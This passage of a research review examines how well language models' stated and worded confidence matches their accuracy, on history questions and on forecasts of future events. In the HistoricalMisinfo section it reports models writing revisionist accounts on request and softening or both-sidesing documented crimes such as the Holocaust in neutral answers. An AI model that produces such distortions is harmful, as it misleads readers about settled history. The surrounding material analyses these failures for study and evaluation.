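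A short, correct answer would meet only a few of the 27 criteria, so these scores don't mean that the best model was wrong 72% of the time. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the answers, and its marks had an average correlation of 0.77 with those of historians. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models tested and came second, so it may have favoured its own answers.

The 97 criteria for integrating different viewpoints come closest to measuring overconfidence. Most models met only 2–12% of them, and the best met 23%. A model that leaves out rival interpretations may make readers think a question is settled, but it might have given those interpretations a reasonable probability if asked. The 97 criteria are also less than 1% of the total. Gao and colleagues discarded questions that were too "highly contested" to mark consistently, so the test provides little evidence of how models handle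 the sharpest disputes.

Extended reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.2's score rose from 11.1 to 14.1, while Gemini 3 Pro's and DeepSeek-V3.2's hardly changed. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey published two months later, reports that nobody had systematically compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on history. These three comparisons are a start, but they again measure only the quality of the answers.

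Results on school exams are very different. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the Matura, the Polish school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 96.6% of the marks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%. The models' remaining mistakes often involved time. When asked which of several documents was the oldest, for example, some models recognised all the documents but put them in the wrong order.

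The essays are more relevant to contested history. Some topics stated a thesis and expected the candidate to argue against it. GPT-5.4 did so in a third of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 78%. The marks hardly differed, averaging 14.69 out of 15 for essays that took the expected side and 14.68 for those that didn't. A model that tends to agree with the thesis in a question could also give a high probability to "Germany caused the war" and, in another session, to "Russia caused the war". A tester should therefore ask about each claim in both directions, and shouldn't treat agreement with a leading question as a sign of firm belief.

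### Why the tests disagree

Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks to find out why some suggest expert-level ability and others dramatic failure. Scores collapsed when the models couldn't have seen the questions in training, when the questions covered the whole world instead of mainly the West, or when the models had to write answers instead of choosing from a list. Hutchinson concludes that historical reasoning is still beyond frontier models.

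The Matura results count somewhat against this conclusion, since the exam includes open-ended questions and half of its material is Polish history. The two best models did almost equally well on Polish and global history, although the other six scored 2 to 11 points lower on the Polish questions. But the exam papers and marking schemes are online, so they may have been in the models' training data. That would fit Hutchinson's first pattern. It would also be a problem for testing confidence, because high confidence is justified when a model has memorized the official answer, and its calibration on such questions is weak evidence of its calibration on questions it has to work out.

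The disagreement between tests also matters because accuracy puts a ceiling on overconfidence. Nobody can be more than 100% confident, so average overconfidence can't exceed 100 minus accuracy:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Highest possible overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Matura | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.6% of marks | About 3 points |
| High-school world history questions from MMLU | GPT-4-Turbo | 95.8% | 4 points |
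| HiST-LLM | GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0% | 47 points |
| HistBench | GPT-4o | 18.6% | 81 points |

MMLU is a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on many school and university subjects. Hauser and colleagues cite GPT-4-Turbo's score on its world history questions, but they warn that high school world history leans towards the West, so such scores don't measure how evenly models know the history of the whole world. Testing GPT-4-Turbo's confidence on these questions could reveal at most 4 points of overconfidence, while testing it on HiST-LLM could reveal up to 47, even though both sets cover historical facts.

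A model's actual overconfidence could be far below these ceilings. A model that gets 18.6% of HistBench right could state 19% confidence every time and have almost no overconfidence. But the ceilings rule out the simplest version of the claim that models are far too sure about the past. On the history that schools teach, the best current models are right so often that they have very little room to be overconfident on average. They could even be underconfident if, for instance, they stated 90% confidence in answers that are right 97% of the time. Any large overconfidence about settled facts would have to appear on more obscure questions.

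### Confidence on general factual questions

SimpleQA is the best-known test of stated confidence on short factual questions. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, collected 4,326 questions on topics including history, science, politics and art. About a third of the answers are dates. The researchers asked four OpenAI models for their best guess and how confident they were in it, as a percentage. All four were right much less often than their percentages implied, although they were more accurate when they gave higher percentages.

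Wei and colleagues also asked each question 100 times and measured how often the most common answer appeared. For o1-preview, an early reasoning model, this frequency roughly matched its accuracy. So the model looked overconfident when it stated its confidence as a number, but well calibrated when they measured how often it repeated an answer. They don't report calibration by topic, so we can't tell whether either result holds for history in particular.

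The way SimpleQA's questions were chosen also affects the result. Question writers kept a question only if at least one of four trial answers, mostly from GPT-4 models, was wrong. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A tester then keeps all 200 questions it got wrong and a random 200 of those it got right. On these 400 questions, the model still states 80% but is right only half the time, so it looks 30 points overconfident. SimpleQA's rule was less extreme, but it would also have made models look more overconfident, at least those similar to the models the writers used. Hard questions tend to produce overconfidence in any case, as Michael and colleagues found, though none of their question sets was about history.

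SimpleQA also treats historical disagreement as a defect. Question writers had to choose questions with a "single, indisputable answer", and the researchers dropped any question that two people answered differently. The researchers later checked 1,000 of the remaining questions and found problems with about 3%. In one case, reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. That question would be useful in a test of confidence about contested facts, because a model should not be certain of the date.

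Models can also show doubt by declining to answer. GPT-4o declined only 1% of the questions and got 38% of the whole set right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% and got 29% of the whole set right, but it was more accurate than GPT-4o on the questions it did answer (44.5% against 38%). HiST-LLM forces models to answer, so it can't measure this difference.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers on MMLU were wrong, compared with 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's figure was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. These results combine history with all the other subjects, and it isn't clear what probability strong wording stands for. GPT-4o was well calibrated if readers take it to mean "about 85% likely", but not if they take it to mean "certain". The Llama models were clearly overconfident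 on either reading.

The most recent figures come from *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions whose evidence was hard to find. The models gave 167 wrong answers, 120 of them (72%) with a stated confidence above 80%. A perfectly calibrated model can produce a similar figure, so this alone doesn't show overconfidence. If such a model states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 questions, it will get about 100 wrong, and all of those will be above 80%. Better evidence of overconfidence is that answers with a stated confidence of 90–100% were right far less often than that. None of these questions were about history, but the result suggests that overconfidence on difficult factual questions has persisted in models from 2026.

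## Measuring how settled a model's historical prose sounds

Chatbots usually answer history questions in prose, without percentages. To test whether that prose sounds too certain, researchers have to convert its wording into a number, either by rating how assertive the text sounds or by translating hedges such as "probably" into probabilities. They can then compare the number with the model's accuracy or with another measure of its confidence.

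### Rating assertiveness

Assertiveness is how strongly a text presents its claims, whether or not they are true. Researchers often use a language model to rate it. *MetaFaith* (2025) instructs the model to give a score from 0 to 1, with "This is certainly the case" scoring higher than "This might be the case".

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells its rater to score a short sentence with no hedge near 100 out of 100. "Augustus died in 14 CE" and "The Romanised population remained in the province" would both score near 100, although only the first warrants that much confidence. The score is a reasonable measure of how confident a sentence sounds to a reader, but a writer may leave out a hedge just to be brief.

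Admissions of ignorance are harder to score. *MetaFaith* gives 1.0 to an answer that avoids the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* puts most non-answers near 0, but puts a firm statement that the information is insufficient near 100. A model that often writes "the evidence doesn't tell us" could therefore score as very assertive or very hesitant depending on the scoring instructions, so a tester should count such sentences separately.

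Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, trained a rater on 800 texts that people had scored for assertiveness. They applied it to GPT-4's explanations of why political claims were true or false. The explanations' assertiveness correlated at only 0.3 with the model's confidence in its verdicts.

They also asked 467 Americans to rate explanations, and the correlation between these ratings and the model's confidence was just 0.15. This figure is lower partly because the researchers had GPT-4o write a more assertive and a less assertive version of each explanation, which changed the wording but not the confidence. The 0.3 is therefore the better estimate. Neither figure shows overconfidence, because wording could follow a model's confidence perfectly and still be too strong throughout.

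### Translating hedge phrases into probabilities

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people score thousands of hedged answers from 0 to 100 and trained a small program to predict the scores. The program's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 when they asked GPT-5 for a score. But they kept only about 13,000 of the 50,000 ratings, after dropping those far from the average for each level of confidence, so ordinary readers disagree about these phrases more than the 7-point error suggests.

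They then measured the calibration error of answers to short factual questions, first in plain prose and then with an instruction to hedge when unsure:

| Model | SimpleQA, plain | SimpleQA, told to hedge | PopQA, plain | PopQA, told to hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Prose is sometimes better calibrated than stated percentages. When GPT-5-mini gave a percentage, its error was lower than with prose on SimpleQA (0.29) but slightly higher than with plain prose on PopQA (0.33).

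A single number for each phrase is also too precise. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat a phrase as a spread of probabilities. They suggest that "maybe" could have the density $6x(1-x)$, which peaks at 50%. The share of this spread between 25% and 75% is

$$\int_{0.25}^{0.75} 6x(1-x)\,dx \approx 0.69$$

So nearly a third of the time, "maybe" would stand for a probability below 25% or above 75%.

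Three leading models tested in 2024 were better calibrated when they chose a phrase than when they gave a number. On science questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.07 with phrases and 0.18 with numbers. But GPT-4o had supplied both the list of phrases and their probabilities, and calibration was worse when researchers used the probabilities that people gave the phrases in a survey. A model's use of "likely" may be well calibrated by the model's own definition and still mislead a reader who takes the word to mean something stronger.

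### Whether a hedge means the same thing each time

If a model consistently gave each hedge its own meaning, a tester could allow for that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence by how rarely the model's other answers contradicted that sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, then used this average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

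For GPT-5, the mean prediction error was 0.11 when the average came from the same set of questions and 0.26 when it came from a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were only 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence, which makes prediction easier. The models distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones much more reliably than they distinguished one hedge from another. Qwen3-32B ranked its hedges similarly across question sets (a correlation of 0.88), but the correlation fell to 0.27 without the unhedged sentences. A tester therefore can't assume that "likely" in an answer about 1914 stands for the same confidence as "likely" in a forecast.

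Models may also use a stronger word than the evidence supports. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, gave models stories in which a toy was in one of three boxes. If the story ruled out two boxes, the toy "has to" be in the third, and if it ruled out only one, the toy "may" be in either of the others. Four small open models chose the right word 51–72% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and four larger ones 80–95%. They did worse when "may" was correct, so their mistakes tended to overstate certainty. The same mistake in history would turn "may have" into "must have". These models are from 2024, and current ones probably do better on stories this simple.

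Counting hedges is easier than rating them but less informative. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people giving quiz advice used hedging words roughly 40% more often than models did. But when models rewrote essays by second-language writers in *The Cost of Perfect English* (2026), one model halved the hedges, GPT-4o kept nearly all of them, and DeepSeek v3.2 added some. The model that halved the hedges also halved the boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim, so its essays weren't necessarily more assertive.

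### The gap between wording and confidence

Some researchers score how closely a model's wording matches its own confidence. If $D$ is how decisive a sentence sounds and $C$ is the model's confidence in it, both from 0 to 1, the score is

$$F = 1 - |D - C|$$

Suppose a model is 60% confident that Latin speakers stayed in Dacia but writes a sentence that readers rate as 95% sure. The score is $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. A model that was 95% confident but sounded only 60% sure would get the same score, so a tester also needs the sign of the gap to tell overstatement from understatement.

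Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, applied this formula to the reasoning that models write before they answer. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the rater, and its ratings of short texts had a correlation of 0.88 with human ratings. Training models to reason at length didn't make their wording match their confidence more closely.

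Wording that matches a model's confidence will still mislead readers if the model is overconfident. In these results, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.68 for decisiveness on a set of very hard expert questions. Its average confidence was between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the method, so its wording roughly matched its confidence on average. But it got only 6% of the questions right. The ratings cover individual steps of reasoning, some of which may have been correct even when the final answer was wrong.

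### HistoricalMisinfo and its scoring scale

The largest test of how models write about politically charged history measures which of two accounts an answer resembles, rather than how settled it sounds. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) collected 500 events from 45 countries and regions in a dataset called HistoricalMisinfo. For each event they wrote a factual account and a revisionist one, meaning a distortion that a government or movement has promoted. The factual account of the 1957 Kyshtym disaster, for example, describes a waste tank explosion that spread radiation across the Urals, while the revisionist account describes a small industrial accident.

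They turned each event into 11 types of prompt, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual account. The table gives the percentage of answers that failed.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Prompts requesting the revisionist account |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
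| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

The last column mostly measures how readily the models follow instructions. A patriotic speech written on request doesn't show whether the model believes it, or how sure the model would sound when answering a neutral question. All five models are small or mid-sized, and stronger ones may behave differently.

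The judges then gave each failed answer a score from 1 to 4:

- 1: the answer presents the revisionist account as the truth.
- 2: it mentions the event but leaves out or softens the worst facts.
- 3: it treats both accounts as equally valid, or presents both on request without concluding which is right.
- 4: it admits the core facts but has flaws such as mild hedging, soft language or small errors.

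Few failed answers endorsed the revisionist account outright (0.8–4.2%, depending on the model). For GPT-4.1-mini, 55% of the scores were 2, 29% were 3 and 16% were 4. Grok-3-mini had the highest share of 3s, at 45%.

This scale suits the denial of documented crimes, and most of the published examples involve it, including denial of the Holocaust and of Stalin's campaigns against Jews. An answer that gives denial equal weight has failed, and "the Holocaust probably happened" is badly underconfident. But even on these topics, one of the neutral prompt types asks for balanced arguments for and against a claim, and an answer can fail for giving them without saying which side is right.

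The scale would work badly on a scholarly dispute because it would reward certainty. Suppose a tester entered Fischer's view, that Germany's leaders knowingly risked a general war in 1914, as the factual account and Ritter's view, that the chancellor miscalculated, as the revisionist one. An answer that explained both views and called the question open would get a 3, and one that leaned towards Fischer but wrote "probably" could get a 4. Both scores count as failures. A flat statement of Fischer's view would pass. If the tester swapped the two accounts, a flat statement of Ritter's view would pass instead.

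The judges' instructions do make an exception when specialists debate how something came about. A judge should then accept other plausible causes, as long as they don't support the revisionist account or excuse the perpetrators. This protects an answer that names a different cause, but probably not one that leaves the choice between the two accounts open. To use this method on real disputes, a tester would need to label each event as settled or disputed beforehand, and give full marks on the disputed ones to answers that present both views in proportion to their support.

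The failure rate also depends on the judge. One judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers to neutral prompts and another failed 28%. The majority verdict matched that of five human raters on 86% of a sample of 30 answers, but the raters were graduate students in language processing, and no historians took part in the project. Model judges may also penalize hedging in general. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), three models acting as reviewers gave confidently worded versions of research papers lower scores after the experimenters added hedges to them.

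### Whether models present rival accounts

A model can use few hedges and still convey doubt by describing more than one view. The best evidence on this comes from *Same question, different history*, in which Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in 12 languages. Of 75,896 answers, 60.5% presented the credit as fully contested, 34.9% put one person first but mentioned a rival or a dispute, and 4.6% gave a single name as settled fact.

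The 4.6% understates what an ordinary user would see, because most of the questions named two candidates ("Who invented X, A or B?"). When the question was "Who invented X?", 11.2% of answers gave a single name, compared with 3.1% when the question named a rival. The rate also varied widely between disputes. It was zero for calculus and 23.6% for insulin, where Frederick Banting is much better known in English than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu. The answers also differed by language. Alexander Popov, Russia's candidate for the invention of radio, appeared in 85% of answers in Russian and 48% in other languages.

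These results suggest that models don't always present disputed history as settled. But famous disputes over inventions are easy cases, because accounts of the invention often include the dispute. A model can also mention a rival claimant and still be poorly calibrated. Most historians now accept that Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, so an answer that calls the question of credit unresolved may express too much doubt.

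There is less evidence on longer accounts and on causes, and it is less favourable. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, gave a model conflicting claims from Romanian and Turkish articles about Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. When they asked it only to summarize the claims, it often adopted one side's version, and a model judge scored its neutrality at 0.47 out of 1. The score rose to 0.97 when they asked it to write as a peer-reviewed historian, and to 1.00 when they told it to preserve the conflict. The test covers a single event, but it suggests that the model could describe the disagreement and didn't do so by default. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that essays on the Chinese examinations scored low on integrating viewpoints.

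In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), a fifth of the causal reasoning scenarios were about history, but history accounted for 33 of the 42 scenarios that at least four of six models got wrong. The paper suggests that historical writing favours single causes and that models learn to do the same, but the failure counts alone don't establish this. No study seems to have measured how often current models give one cause when historians propose several.

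### Marking one explanation at two levels of certainty

Here is a short account of Rome's departure from Dacia in a settled tone:

> Rome abandoned Dacia in the 270s because the Goths had made it impossible to defend. The army and the officials left, but the Latin-speaking population stayed, and today's Romanians descend from it.

And here is a version that expresses more doubt:

> Rome withdrew its army and officials from Dacia in the 270s. Pressure from the Goths was probably one reason, but the cost of the frontier and the need for troops elsewhere may have mattered as much. Some Latin speakers may have stayed. Most Romanian historians trace today's Romanians to them, while many Hungarian historians think the Romanians' ancestors came from the Balkans centuries later.

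A rater should mark each claim separately. The figures below are rough readings of the wording on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Claim | Settled version | Doubtful version |
|---|---|---|
| Rome left in the 270s | 100, which is fine because nobody disputes it | 100, for the same reason |
| The Goths were the reason | 100, with no other cause | 70, but only for "one reason", with two others named |
| Latin speakers stayed | 100 | 50 |
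| The Romanians descend from them | 100, with no rival view | No score, because the text reports two views and takes neither side |

A single score for the whole passage would hide where the hedges are. A version with "perhaps in the 270s" and no other hedges would sound less assertive overall, but its hedge would be on the only claim that doesn't need one. The second row also shows that a writer can reduce certainty by changing the claim itself. "One reason" is much more likely to be true than "the reason", even without the word "probably".

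An automatic rater is most likely to misjudge the last row. "Most Romanian historians trace today's Romanians to them" contains no hedge, so the rater might score it 100. But it expresses certainty only about what those historians think. The rater should also record whose view it is and whether the text gives the rival view.

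## Testing confidence about future events

Forecasts eventually have outcomes, so a tester can measure overconfidence in them directly. Several groups have published calibration results that seem to contradict each other. In one test, four of five models were 9 to 16 percentage points overconfident. In another, the models were better calibrated than a betting market. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions the researchers chose and the information they made available to the models.

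### How researchers build a forecasting test

Researchers first need questions with clear outcomes. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. According to Epoch AI, some come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people bet on or predict events, and a program generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Other researchers pick scheduled events, as Cash and colleagues did with American football games and the Oscars.

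The next step is to fix an information date, after which the forecaster can't use any news. This is easy for open questions because nobody knows the answer yet. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a live test that takes 20 new events a day from Kalshi, an American prediction market. Every model gets the same news summaries and market prices, and forecasts each event several times as its end approaches. The researchers drop forecasts made in the last three hours before an event ends, when the result depends mostly on who has the latest news.

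Someone then has to decide whether the event happened. Kalshi's contracts have legally binding rules for this, which leaves little room for argument.

Finally, the tester needs a baseline to compare the model with. The simplest is the base rate, the share of questions that resolve "yes". If 40% do, a forecaster who always says 40% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24, despite knowing nothing about any particular question. The market price is harder to beat, because traders lose money if they ignore useful information. A contract that costs 80 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a probability of about 80%.

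### Forecasting from memory

In KalshiBench, the December 2025 test described earlier, Nel gave the models only each question and its resolution rules. The questions closed in October and November 2025. Claude's knowledge cutoff was in April, and the other models' were between June and the start of October. Nel told the models in the prompt to be calibrated and asked for the probability of "yes", so every "no" answer should have come with a probability below 50%. The last two columns show how often it did.

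| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | "No" answers | Figures below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 points | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 points | 204 | 42 |
| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 points | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 points | 231 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 points | 228 | 117 |

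Only Claude mostly followed the instruction. The other three models seem to have made the same mistake as GPT-5.2, at least some of the time, by giving their confidence in "no" instead of the probability of "yes". This would have inflated their published calibration errors, which range from 0.28 to 0.40, compared with 0.12 for Claude. It also undermines Nel's finding that only Claude beat the base rate.

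The overconfidence column is more reliable, because the average counts a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no". With 300 questions, chance could move a model's accuracy by about 5 points either way, so Claude may not have been overconfident, but the other four models almost certainly were. On answers given with more than 90% confidence, DeepSeek was wrong 15% of the time, Claude 21% and Qwen 32%.

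In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) also gave models only the question. They used 3,000 Polymarket questions, half of which had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. On the later half, four Claude models showed some skill, but not much, with Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the base rate. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, which was not clearly better than the base rate, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B did worse than the base rate. The study doesn't compare the models with market prices.

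Li and colleagues report calibration separately for Claude Opus. On the later questions, miscalibration added 0.012 to the model's Brier score. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the model's probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points away from how often the events happened. Li and colleagues don't report whether the probabilities were too extreme or too cautious.

On the earlier questions, which Opus's training text could have covered, miscalibration added 0.023, for a typical gap of about 15 points. Opus was better at telling events that happened from events that didn't on these questions, but its probabilities matched the actual frequencies less closely. This is weak evidence that models are more overconfident about the past, because the two halves contain different questions, the margins of error overlap, and the error could be overconfidence or underconfidence. The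 events were also recent and had agreed outcomes, unlike contested history.

### Forecasting with news and market prices

Models look much better calibrated in Prophet Arena, where they see both news and prices. Yang and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, and highlight five of them:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
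| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

All five models had a lower calibration error than the market. Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, and its lead of 0.003 is well within the margin of error. The models had a big advantage because they could start from the market price and adjust it. In a test on 100 events that varied the information provided, models given only prices did almost as well as models given prices and news, and models given neither did worst.

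The large number of unlikely outcomes may also have improved calibration. The 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event. If 50 people are competing for one prize, a model that gives each of them a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated even if it has no information about any of them.

Yang and colleagues describe the models as more conservative than the market because the models usually gave lower probabilities to outcomes that then happened. But the comparison covers only those outcomes. A forecaster who moved every probability towards 50% would look cautious about outcomes that happened and too generous about those that didn't. The result suggests that the models were less extreme than traders, but not that they were underconfident.

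Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models questions from Metaculus, mostly from the summer of 2024, along with news summaries. On the main set of 334 questions, OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.135. Lu compares this with 0.149 for a human crowd, but the crowd's score comes from an earlier study with different questions, so the comparison doesn't show that o3 beat the crowd.

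Lu also concludes that experts were far better than o3, but this compares the experts' median score across questions, 0.0225, with o3's average. The experts' average was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's. It is much higher than their median because a few confident misses can raise an average Brier score a lot. The experts answered only 157 of the questions, so the study doesn't settle whether they or o3 forecast better.

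The calibration charts show that most models were overconfident about events they judged likely, and fairly well calibrated about events they gave less than a 10% chance. GPT-4.1 stayed close to perfect calibration up to about 70%, but its accuracy fell sharply above that. Qwen3-32B was almost certain that some events would happen, but only half of them did.

### The latest results against human forecasters

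When *ForecastBench* appeared in 2024, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat the best model. They were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which covers models tested up to October 2025. By July 2026, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked first, and it and models from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Entrants could use search tools, extra training and combinations of models, so a chatbot without these additions may do worse.

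A score on the market questions is hard to interpret without knowing how well the market did. *The copier line* calculates that a forecaster who copied the displayed price would score 70.93 out of 100. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly lower. Cassi's best entry scored 5.67 points higher and the superforecasters 4.67 higher, but neither lead was significant after a correction for the number of entries tested.

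Metaculus runs tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier. A team of all 274 systems in the summer 2026 round lost by 12 points. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in an open Metaculus competition that August.

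These results measure skill and are only weak evidence about calibration. If a forecaster's probabilities are all 10 points too extreme, its Brier score is only $0.1^2 = 0.01$ worse, and slightly better judgment about which events will happen could make up for that. An AI system could therefore match superforecasters and still be noticeably overconfident. No published study seems to report separate calibration figures for the systems now at the top of these rankings. The newest models with calibration figures for forecasts, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are from around the turn of 2026.

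### Why some tests find overconfidence and others don't

Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.041 in Prophet Arena but 0.104 in a test from *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), where it was overconfident. The second test used 1,614 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. It excluded sports, which made up three quarters of the events in Prophet Arena, and the model saw only the question, without the market price it was given in Prophet Arena. Either difference could explain the result, though the price seems especially important. A model that stays close to a reasonable price can't be badly overconfident, even if it would be without the price.

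The questions matter even when the model and the method stay the same. Dai and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on 3,208 questions from Kalshi:

| Qwen3-32B | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.6% | 60.5% |
| Brier score | 0.158 | 0.238 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Chance of ranking an event that happened above one that didn't | 66% | 65% |

The model ranked events about as well on Kalshi as on the first set, and its calibration was slightly better, even though its Brier score was much worse. The likely explanation is that outcomes on the first set were more lopsided, which makes a low Brier score easier to get. For the same reason, comparing Brier scores between a history test and a forecasting test could be misleading.

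A correction that works on one set of questions can also fail on another. Dai and colleagues used earlier questions from Metaculus and Polymarket to fit a curve that adjusts stated probabilities to improve calibration. On new questions from those sites, the curve cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034. The same kind of curve raised Qwen3-32B's error on Kalshi from 0.097 to 0.148. If a correction doesn't transfer between forecasting sites, we have little reason to expect one fitted to forecasts to work on disputed history.

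Base rates may also explain why models are most overconfident about events they judge likely. *Hindcast* found that 83% of 3,427 Polymarket questions had resolved "no". Most proposed events don't happen, even when there is a plausible story about how they might. A model that gives too much weight to the story will state too many high probabilities. Its low probabilities will still look accurate, because "no" is usually right. The human crowd in Dai and colleagues' study had a calibration error of 0.055, about half that of Claude Sonnet 4 or Qwen3-32B. But at least on Polymarket, this figure seems to use prices from the whole time a question was open, in which case the crowd had later information than the models.

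The prompt can reverse the direction of the error. Lu also asked models to write a scene, set on the day a question resolved, in which two famous forecasters discuss the result. With this prompt, two Claude Sonnet models were severely underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. Calibration also depends on how the probability is read out. Dai and colleagues let Qwen3-32B reason, then read the probabilities it gave to the words "Yes" and "No". Its calibration error was 0.230, about twice the error of its stated forecasts.

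### Questions that have already resolved

To avoid waiting for events, many researchers test models on questions with known outcomes and ask what the model would have predicted beforehand. This test is fair only if the outcome hasn't leaked through a search engine or the model's training text. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on text that contains the result.

Leakage makes a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and would get 70 right, so it is 20 points overconfident. Then suppose its search results reveal the outcomes of half the questions. It answers those 50 correctly with 100% confidence. On the other 50, it still states 90% confidence and gets 35 right. Its average confidence is now 95% and its accuracy is 85%, so it appears only 10 points overconfident.

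Leaked outcomes may have affected some published claims that AI matches human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a test on 177 resolved Metaculus questions in which a model scored 0.0934 and the human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). The review notes that the model may have seen outcomes because of confusion about its cutoff date and wrong dates in Google's search results. The model also beat the crowd only after the researchers recalibrated its forecasts, which they didn't do for the crowd's. Without recalibration, the model scored 0.0999.

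*Hindcast* keeps models from finding outcomes through search by limiting them to a frozen archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. Each question has its own cutoff, usually the day before the market closed or the last day of the archive, whichever came first. The database uses timestamps to return only posts written before the cutoff, and because the archive never changes, nobody can edit an old post to include the outcome. Models could also learn outcomes in training, so *Hindcast* uses models released before the test period, which means newer models will need newer questions.

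With the leaks closed, search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine open models tested. Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.234 to 0.179. But the 216 test questions probably favoured search, because the researchers kept only those for which an automated judge found strong evidence in the archive for the outcome that actually occurred. A forecaster can't choose questions this way, because the outcomes aren't known beforehand.

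Search helped most with sports and awards and did the most harm on entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a particular song would reach number one, and nearly all of those resolved "no". Without search, the models usually said "no". With search, they found fans who were excited about the song and treated this as evidence that it would succeed. More information can therefore make a forecaster more confident and less accurate. (Something similar could happen with history, if a model reads many enthusiastic accounts of one side's theory.)

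In other cases, search reduced accuracy but improved the probability estimates. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66% to 60%, while its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230, because its wrong forecasts were less confident.

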